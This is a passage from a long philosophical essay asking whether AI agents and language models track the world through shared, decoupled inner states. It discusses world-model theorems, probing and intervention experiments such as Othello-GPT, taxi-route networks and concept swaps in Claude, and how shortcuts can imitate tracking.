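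The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. To get through a door on the next step, an agent needs to know only which door is most likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the two doors opened 70 and 20 per cent of the time or 90 and 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any single probability. For example, if every action had the same effects, every choice would be equally good, whatever those effects were.

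They also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. These agents were model-based, so they certainly contained a model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works, but it does not show that model-free training produces such models.

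Work from 2026 extends the theorem and narrows what we should expect from it. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves versions of it for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that can't observe everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents are never competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that always chooses the same action for a given goal and current state must fall below any fixed standard on some deep enough goal, because small failings add up. For example, an agent 99 per cent as good as possible at each of 500 independent sub-goals would succeed at the whole sequence less than 1 per cent as often as an ideal agent.

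Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For the door in the example, with the same depth and δ = 0.1, their bound is about 0.03. An agent can thus have an accurate record of the transitions it depends on and a completely wrong record of the rest. This also seems to describe belief better, since a woman may know her own street perfectly and have false beliefs about the next town.

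### Whether a recoverable model is an inner state

Richens and colleagues acknowledge showing only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. An agent could in principle have a huge table with a separate entry for each combination of goal and history. If the entries were right, the procedure would extract the door's 70 per cent probability from them, but nothing in the agent would represent that probability. Each entry would control one action in one situation, as in a detection system.

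The theorem therefore supports interpretationists such as Dennett more than it supports Sterelny. It shows that an observer can infer an accurate picture of the world from an agent's goals and choices, but not that a single inner state underlies all those choices.

One reason to think the agent has a shared state is that it would need to store less. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each action could lead to at most five states, which makes up to 500 probabilities. With 100 attempts per question, each probability determines the answers to 100 questions like the one about the door. A table would need up to 50,000 entries for these questions alone, while an agent that stored the probabilities could work out every answer from at most 500 numbers. As with the vervet's general eagle state, the reduced storage makes a shared state likely but doesn't prove that there is one.

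A shared state doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how one network can both predict the world and choose actions. A representation is decoupled if the same information is available for different choices. An experimenter could test for this by making the door open only 30 per cent of the time and retraining the agent on a single goal that involves it. If the agent's choices for other goals involving the door change accordingly, they probably depend on a shared record. If only the retrained choice changes, the agent may have something more like a lookup table.

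*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) starts from the agent's memory instead of its choices. It examines what the memory must contain for an agent to act competently when it faces a family of similar worlds and has to learn from experience which one it is in. This is closer to Sterelny's question.

### When training favours decoupling

Training on one fixed reward puts little pressure on an agent to represent the world separately from its goals. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), standard model-free learning improves internal representations only as far as they help with the current task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward carries only n log m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is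 about 46 bits. Even recording one probability for each of the 100 state-action pairs, to the nearest per cent, would take about 666 bits.

Agents trained this way can also depend on cues that happen to work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, chosen to be simpler than the originals. Overall, every agent did significantly worse on the variations. This is at least as much a failure of robust tracking as of decoupling, because an agent might have a flexible record of the game but fail to recognise its parts when they look different.

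The Sokoban agent had only one kind of reward and still learned how boxes move. The boxes, walls and targets were in different places in every level, so an agent that had memorised what to do on each board would have failed on a new one. The important factor seems to be how many different problems the agent's knowledge has to solve, and these can vary a great deal even when the reward stays the same, so the Sokoban agent doesn't seem to be a counterexample. The problems also need to extend over several steps, or the agent could get by with knowing which action is best.

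Varying the goals adds a further pressure, because the same situation then calls for different actions. *EVOKE* (2026) directly tests whether agents can choose actions that fit the goal, using 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that the agents had not seen. Both goals in a pair came with the same situation, history and available actions, but no action made progress towards both. An agent passed only if its top choice was right for each goal. The starting agent passed on 19.5 per cent of pairs, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that suited the other goal. Training on data with altered goals more than doubled its success rate.

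This is close to Papineau's test. It shows that an agent can act largely out of habit until its training makes habit fail, but not that one inner state guides both choices.

Training an agent to predict may have some of the same effect without changing its goals. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model-free agents that also learned to predict matched or surpassed a model-based agent across many tasks. They didn't plan with their predictions, but information that helps predict what comes next is less closely tied to one reward than an estimate of an action's value is.

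An experimenter could test how closely the Sokoban agent's knowledge is tied to its one goal by changing the goal, for example to pushing every box into a corner. If the agent could learn the new task with new weights only where the network marks the targets, while keeping the weights that extend routes, its knowledge of how boxes move would serve a second goal. If it had to relearn how pushing works, that knowledge was only ever part of its ability to get boxes onto targets.

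## What language models track, and through which cues

The Sokoban agent at least acts on its boxes, whereas some language models are trained only on text. Some philosophers doubt that such a model can track anything in the world, robustly or otherwise, because they think a system that receives only text has no contact with the world.

### The objection that models meet only text

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines a simple question-answering system that correctly replies that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model at its core only estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The same model will complete "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", which involves no such fact. An encyclopedia also contains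 the fact about Burundi, but we don't think it believes anything.

Shanahan's main reason is that having beliefs about a shared world requires being able to correct them using evidence from that world. Someone unsure about Burundi can look at a map or ask a friend, but a bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. He leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He finds talk of belief more reasonable when the model is part of a larger system that consults reference works, checks its statements against images or controls a robot, though he urges caution there too. One of his worries is that a model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a cue such as the kennel rather than to the dog itself.

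Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the objection fails to distinguish what a network is trained to do from how it does it. Natural selection favors reproduction, not true belief, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might likewise predict text better by representing what the text is about.

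Goldstein and Levinstein add in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that cats affect a model's activations, since cats cause people to write about cats and the model learns from that writing. The causal chain is long, but animals depend on intermediaries too. The cockroach detects the toad only through moving air. Tracking depends on how well the intermediary corresponds to the thing, and text is weak in this respect. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that we often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a coconut nearby.

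In Sterelny's terms, text is a translucent environment, and it becomes hostile when people write to deceive. For example, Shanahan points out that a model completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed in the same way as a sentence about who first walked on the Moon. Robust tracking is most useful in such environments, so the loose fit between words and things doesn't show that a predictor can't track anything, and is a reason to expect a good predictor to rely on more than single words.

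Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence that a network can track a hidden source comes from Shai and others. They trained networks on symbols from a process whose hidden states changed randomly and affected which symbol came next. The networks saw only the symbols, but their activations encoded how likely each hidden state was and contained information about symbols beyond the next one.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against the related view that a language model is a huge look-up table of memorised patterns. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12, but some networks succeed on inputs unlike any in their training. Yetman leaves open whether these networks' representations are about the world or only about the text, so he answers just part of the objection.

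Shanahan's demand that beliefs be open to correction by evidence is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model's weights don't change after training, so the bare model can't discover that a border has since moved. However, its activations change with what it reads, and Goldstein and Levinstein count this as changing its mind within a conversation. They also describe coding agents that run tests and revise their work when a plan fails. Shanahan's objection is strong against a bare model, but much weaker against one that can check its words against outside results.

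### What several cues would be

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant how to reach an island on a day when the ferry isn't running. The assistant might register this in several ways.

| Cue | Example | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Another wording | "There won't be a crossing today" | The model overlooks the negation |
| Another language | The same notice in French | A bad translation |
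| Indirect evidence | The waves are five metres high | A ferry built for rough seas |
| An image | A photo of the ferry tied up | The photo is from last winter |
| A tool result | A timetable service lists no departures | A fault in the service |

As with the warbler's egg, several cues help most when their errors are independent. If the company announces a cancellation by mistake, its notice, a paraphrase and a French translation will all be wrong. Having all three helps protect the assistant against misreading a sentence, but not against a false report. The photo and the timetable service give more protection because their errors have other causes.

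We know most about how models track concepts across languages. Goldstein and Levinstein report on work that traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turned particular inputs into outputs. The same core features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret) were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and only the last step used separate machinery for each language. In an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, some features responded to both text and images.

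These are several cues to the same thing, but that thing is usually a topic. A state that is active whenever a text or picture concerns ferries doesn't indicate whether the ferry is running. Researchers also need to find states that differ depending on whether a ferry is running.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for belief-like states, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. They have in mind a state that marks a claim as true or false and that a researcher would read with a probe.

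| Standard | What it requires | How it relates to Sterelny's distinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | The claims marked as true are mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | Tracking, perhaps through one cue |
| **Coherence** | Rewordings get the same mark, negations get the opposite mark, and the marking extends to combined claims | Robust tracking across wordings, and some of what inference needs |
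| **Uniformity** | The same code marks truth for cities, numbers and people | Not required for either, but helpful for both |
| **Use** | The model relies on the marks in producing its output | Needed for decoupling, but not enough for it |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth usually goes together with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or matching what most Westerners think. A probe that seems to detect truth could be detecting any of these properties instead.

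We can test coherence without knowing the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but "even" and "odd" can't both be marked true in a coherent set of marks. A state that responds to "the cup is to the right of the dog" should respond in the same way to "the dog is to the left of the cup". This consistency is close to robust tracking, with each wording as a cue.

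Uniformity fits Sterelny's distinction least well, since an animal could store places in one code and faces in another and still track both well. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a researcher can't read beliefs about new subjects if each subject has its own code. A common code might also make it easier for other parts of the network to use the information.

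If a model used its truth marks only to answer "true" or "false", the marks would meet the use standard but would not be decoupled, because they would serve only one response. Experiments that edit or implant facts provide better evidence about decoupling, because they can show how far a change spreads.

### A board that the network never saw

The best-known evidence of tracking comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move can turn over discs already there. Kenneth Li and others (2022) trained the network to continue lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

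According to Yetman, up to 99.99 per cent of Othello-GPT's moves were legal. Li and others then retrained the model without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on games of every kind. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, which memorised games could not explain. Probes could also identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

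To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations as if a disc had changed colour. The network's predicted moves then fitted the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to it. Nanda and others (2023) found that much simpler probes worked if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They also found that late in a game the network often computed its move before it computed the board, which it hardly needs at that stage because almost every empty square is a legal move.

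In Othello, the state of one square can depend on many earlier moves, and players can reach the same position by making moves in a different order. A network that registers the position therefore has some of the independence from particular inputs that robust tracking requires. But a list of moves determines the board, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are essentially a grammar for such lists. Othello-GPT shows that a network can track a board it was never shown, but it doesn't settle whether a network can track things like ferries and cities through text.

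### Places, dates and colours

Work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark is more relevant to that question. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events and trained probes on the activations. The probes could predict where a place was and when an event happened. The models encoded location in the same way for cities and landmarks, and changes to the prompt made little difference.

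Williams warns against concluding too quickly that the models represent geography. Almost any two things match structurally in some way, so a match counts as representation only if the system exploits it to do something successfully. The match with geography might also be a by-product of a match with something else, for instance with how often names occur together. People may mention Lyon more often with Marseille than with Oslo, so a model's map of these co-occurrences could resemble a map of Europe. To decide between these possibilities, an experimenter could shift a city's position in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring towns shift with it.

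An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gives some evidence that a model uses such a structure. According to Yetman, they gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on colours from elsewhere. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which made every pair wrong but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36 per cent. Memorised pairs would not have helped in the rotated version, so the model must have used the relations. Its accuracy was low, though partly because "wine" counted as an error where the expected answer was "dark red".

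### Probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. This happened even with probes that had been trained on other negated sentences.

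The probes seem to have learned something that went along with truth in the original sentences but had no fixed relation to it in the negated ones. If they had detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, and ignored "not", they would have been wrong about the negated version whenever they were right about the original. Their accuracy should then have fallen from 80 per cent to 20, but the actual results are closer to chance.

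Collin Burns and others tried to find truth through coherence alone, without giving the probe labels for which sentences were true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and found it fragile too. Coherence doesn't single out truth, since other sets of claims, such as what most Westerners believe, may be just as coherent.

These are mainly failures of the probes. As Yetman points out, an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, because a better one might find it. Samuel Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones and tested it by intervention. Moving the activations along such a direction can change whether a model calls a statement true, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. But the direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann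 and Levinstein take as weak evidence against uniformity. They add that a more complicated code could still prove uniform if researchers learned where to look. For example, probes for compound statements work better in later layers, perhaps because the model has to assess the parts first.

A probe for truth also tests for more than most belief-like states need. A vervet can register an eagle without marking a sentence about the eagle as true, and Othello-GPT tracks the board in the same direct way. A language model, however, processes many false claims, so it may also need to separate what a text asserts from what is true. Even without a general marker of truth, it could still track many particular things.

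To show that a truth marker holds across contexts, a researcher would have to train a probe on one kind of material, then vary everything else without retraining it. A probe trained on short statements about cities should also work on a claim about medicine in the middle of a long conversation, or on a sentence that a character in a story believes but the story shows to be false. It should also be tested on claims that are true but widely disbelieved, because truth and popular opinion differ on those claims. The results above concern models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish limits on current ones.

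### Two routes to the same corner

A network can make very good predictions while poorly tracking what it is predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it tracks nothing about the grid.

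For a more realistic case, they trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east, east". One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random routes.

Both networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training were the shortest possible. A probe could read the current intersection from the first network's activations 91 per cent of the time, and from the second's 99 per cent.

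Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes as equivalent when they led to the same corner and had the same destination. The possible continuations from that corner are identical, so a network that tracks its location should accept exactly the same ones after either route. They called this compression. They also tested distinction, which is whether a network accepts different continuations when the corner or the destination differs.

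| | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on random routes | 50% | 100% |

Compression tests robust tracking, because each route is a different cue to the same location. The distinction test is a little unfair to the first network, which had never seen a legal but roundabout route and so had reason to treat one as unlikely. The compression test is also strict. It counted a continuation as accepted only if the network gave every turn a probability above 1 per cent, so a slight difference around that threshold could make the network appear to treat two routes to the same location differently.

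Vafa and colleagues' detour experiment avoids both problems. At each turn, they replaced the network's choice, with some probability, with another legal turn chosen at random. They then checked whether the network still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
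| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Given the drop to 69 per cent, the first network seems to have failed on nearly every ride that included a detour. The size of the training set implies that an average ride had about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of rides that long would have none (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). Yet the network had learned to find its way between almost any two corners, so after a detour it only had to register the new corner and continue as if the ride had started there.

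The probe had identified the current intersection from this network's activations nine times out of ten. Either the network didn't use that information to choose its turns, or its activations contained the information only on rides like those in training. In both cases, the probe's success was a poor indicator of what the network could do.

The network trained on random routes had reached each corner in many ways, and it did far better. Even so, when Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its routes, many streets ran in impossible directions or passed over others. They found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on compression and distinction and failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games did well on all three. As with the reinforcement-learning agents, varied training seems to matter more than skilled examples.

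They also gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on compression, which means that when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often judged new statements differently depending on which set it had read. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression score, 0.53. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now, but anyone could run the same test on a current one.

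### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a network differently, by looking at how it learns something new. They trained it on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had used anything like this law to predict the orbits, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the forces.

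The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the predictions. It found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law each time.

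It is possible to predict where a planet will be without knowing about the forces that move it. Johannes Kepler did so by describing orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, relays a comparison from Jacob Andreas. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, shows where the planets will be next month, but only something like a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier. A network could predict well in the way a good orrery does, tracking the shapes of orbits but having no state for the forces behind them.

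In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the untrained network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover a bin's position only roughly (R² = 0.86). The network's representation of a circular orbit is therefore blurred, and without a measure of distance it can hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

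Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points, as Kepler would have done. When it could see only the most recent positions, its activations came to represent forces. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

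next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so a network that can't fit the whole curve has to find the acceleration, which depends on the force. The original failure therefore doesn't show that this type of network can't learn forces. It does show that nearly perfect prediction is compatible with either kind of representation, and that small choices in training can decide between them.

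Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked how they labelled the rest. A network that relies on board positions should give the same position the same label, whatever moves led to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and an otherwise identical network that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71. Training on games had apparently not made the network more likely to label the same position consistently.

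It also tended to give different positions the same label, especially when they allowed the same next moves. This result is less damaging than the first, because a network that represents positions well might also treat similar ones alike. Still, it suggests that the network, like MuZero's model, ignores differences that don't affect its predictions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the successful interventions on Othello-GPT, but they don't contradict them. The interventions showed that a network used its representation of the board to choose moves, while the labelling test showed that networks did not readily use such a representation for a new purpose. By that standard, Othello-GPT may have a well-informed state that serves one task.

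### How shortcuts imitate tracking

A shortcut is a rule that works because of an accident of the training examples. Mitchell describes a network that learned to judge from photos whether skin lesions were malignant. It was more likely to answer "malignant" if the photo contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Another system, which had mastered the video game Breakout, failed when researchers moved its paddle by a few pixels. In Sterelny's terms, each system relied on something like a single cue in an environment where that cue happened to be reliable.

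One such rule is easy to expose, but thousands of them can cover nearly everything that comes up in training. The taxi network might have had one set of rules for rides that start north along a certain avenue and another for rides that approach from the east. Together these rules would produce excellent directions, even if nothing in the network represented the fact that two rides had reached the same corner.

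Whether reliance on narrow rules is a problem depends on whether the rules feed a common state or each produce a separate answer. The reed warbler may also rely on a few simple rules, but they all contribute to one judgment about the egg. Some researchers have found that Othello-GPT relies on a patchwork of rules alongside its model of the board, so the same question applies to it.

Varying the cues one at a time won't always show whether a model combines them or has a separate rule for each. A travel assistant with separate rules for cancellation notices, high waves and empty timetables would pass a test of each cue. A better test uses two cues that are not enough on their own. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the ferry isn't running, or odds of 1 to 4, and that fog and an empty car park each triple the odds. Either cue alone raises them to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent, and the assistant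 should still tell the traveller to go. Both together raise them to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and it should change its advice, whereas an assistant whose separate rules each require a convincing cue would still say to go.

A large enough network could also have a special rule for fog with an empty car park, but there are so many such combinations that a tester can choose ones that training probably did not cover. The detours tested the taxi network this way by bringing it to familiar corners along unfamiliar routes.

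Behaviour alone still can't prove which arrangement a system has. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, collecting her children from school on an unfamiliar route. She may use a map, try every road, or follow a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in her town. If we know only that she came home with the children, we can't tell which method she used. We could learn more by blocking a road or looking at what she had on her phone.

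Researchers can both find and change the states inside a network. With an assistant that gives advice about a ferry, they could find the state that differs when it reads a cancellation notice, then set that state to "running" while it reads the notice, a report of high waves, or an empty timetable. If its advice changes in the same way each time, the cues probably work through one state. If only its response to the notice changes, the assistant has a separate rule for notices, even if it handles the other cues well.

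## Whether one inner state of a language model serves many tasks

An assistant might combine all its evidence about the ferry in one state but use that state for only one task, such as answering "Should I go to the harbour?" To test whether the state is decoupled, an experimenter has to look at its effects as well as its causes. She could set the state to "running" on a day without ferries, then ask the assistant which bus to catch, whether to cancel the hotel on the island, and what to write to a friend waiting on the other side. The state serves every task whose answer changes to fit, and any other answers depend on something else.

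A probe can't replace this test because it doesn't show whether the network uses a fact at all, let alone whether one part uses it or many.

A model's answers on different tasks may agree because many parts of the model read one shared state, or because each task has its own copy of the fact and training has corrected all the copies. We can tell which only by changing the state that one task uses and checking whether the answers on the other tasks change too.

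The question applies both to facts in a model's current activations, such as whether today's ferry is running, and to facts stored in its weights during training, such as how hot an oven should be for a cake.

### A step by way of Texas

A model could complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model, used it to guess which features mattered, and tested those guesses on the model itself.

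Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model no longer answered with a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

So the Texas step affects the answer, although it works alongside a shortcut. But this experiment tests only one use of the model's inner state for Texas, finding a capital. The example may also be favourable, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

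In their work on arithmetic, they found a feature with more uses. It is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active when the model is about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, they also seem to feed into the calculation of 27. This is the pattern of a decoupled representation, where the response depends on the state together with what else the system registers.

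### Words planned in advance

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line, about a carrot, ended in "grab it", with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead, so the planned word influenced the earlier words in the line as well as the rhyme. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of them.

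They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some plans. Like the Sokoban agent's routes, a planned rhyme is closer to an intention than to a belief. It is at most a weak example of a detached representation, since a line about a carrot already hints at a rabbit.

### Who saw what in a story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how three open models keep track of facts in a story that may or may not be needed later. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The task is to state what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds.

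Most of Prakash and colleagues' detailed results are for Llama-3-70B. These results suggest that the model tags each character, container and drink as first or second. It stores the tags for Carla, her container and the second drink together at the word "coffee". When asked about Carla, the model first retrieves "second drink", then uses that to retrieve "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

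To test this, they ran the model on another story in which Carla came first and her drink was tea. They copied activations from the end of that run into the end of the original run. After layer 56, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both questions. At that stage, the activations carried only "first drink", which in the original story was beer. This is hard to explain if the model was recalling a memorised answer.

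Another experiment used sentences that say whether one character can see the other. Changing the activations at such a sentence affected the answer in layers 10 to 23, and changing them at the question affected it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer was affected only when both were changed. The explanation is that the model makes two copies of a tag, one at the sentence and one at the question, and finds the information by matching them. Changing only one copy breaks the match. So the model does have copies, but it makes them from one source as it reads, and training doesn't have to keep each pair in agreement.

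These models process text from left to right, so what they store at "coffee" can't depend on a question that comes later. The same record is therefore available whatever the question is. But different questions might use different parts of it, and Prakash and colleagues asked only what a character believes a container holds.

### One swap, sixteen functions

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) comes closer to the ferry test. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds a direction in the model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. On average over a thousand prompts, moving the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later.

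To replace one concept with another, the researchers exchange the strengths of two such directions. If h is the original activation, v_F and v_C are the directions for France and China, and c_F and c_C are their strengths, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F).

Researchers swapped part of the model's activation and left the rest unchanged. They made the same swap in sentences about France's capital, its language and its continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead.

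They then tried 16 functions of this kind, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per function. The right answer for the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

These totals don't show how often all four answers about a concept changed together. Each of the 48 swaps was tested with four functions. If the 76 successes were scattered at random, we would expect about one swap to change all four answers, compared with 19 if the successes were perfectly clustered. If the functions share a state, the successes should cluster, because a swap that works for one function should work for the others. Swaps of countries worked most reliably and swaps of number words worked poorly, which is some sign of clustering.

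The failures are less evidence against a shared state than they seem, because they occurred mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. If c_F is small, c_F − c_C is small too, so the swap changes little. The model may represent small numbers in some other way, and that representation could still be shared across tasks.

### Most of what a probe finds

The same study compared the lens with a more ordinary method of finding concepts, using 90 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations over various prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens directions typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the result's variance.

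| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The part made up of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | 6% |

Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. The rest had most of its effect through the lens directions.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at the company's request, considers whether the direction for France contains some of the direction for Paris, so that swapping countries also swaps capitals. It also considers whether both words share a general "Frenchness". Swapping the intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against both ideas. The reviewer finds this fairly convincing, but reports that in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B,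 the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts.

The lens is imprecise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it works mainly with single tokens, so "photo" might indicate photoperiodism or something else. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that an average over many contexts need not behave like any one of them. These are good reasons to distrust a list of words the lens produces, but they are weaker objections to the swaps, where the researchers predicted a particular new answer and often got it.

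### Tasks that don't use the shared state

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for Spanish and French while it processed the question. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it could still detect whether the passage contained a sentence in another language. The results were similar for eight passages. The lens could read the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so a probe would not have revealed the difference.

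*J-Space*, an article about the study, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one. This is probably right, but the researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model might have relied on its unaltered activations for the Spanish words when continuing the passage.

An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. The model read text with lines of a fixed width. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, and when the model was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. But when the model continued the text, it still broke lines in the same places. The lens showed no numbers during that task, so there was nothing to swap. The information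 that determined the line breaks must have had another form.

The line-breaking state may serve only one task, like the state of a detection system, while the number the model reports can also serve as a premise for further steps. The same model can therefore have both a shared state and a more specialised one for a single fact. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. The strongest form of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step almost to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative.

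### Edited facts and their consequences

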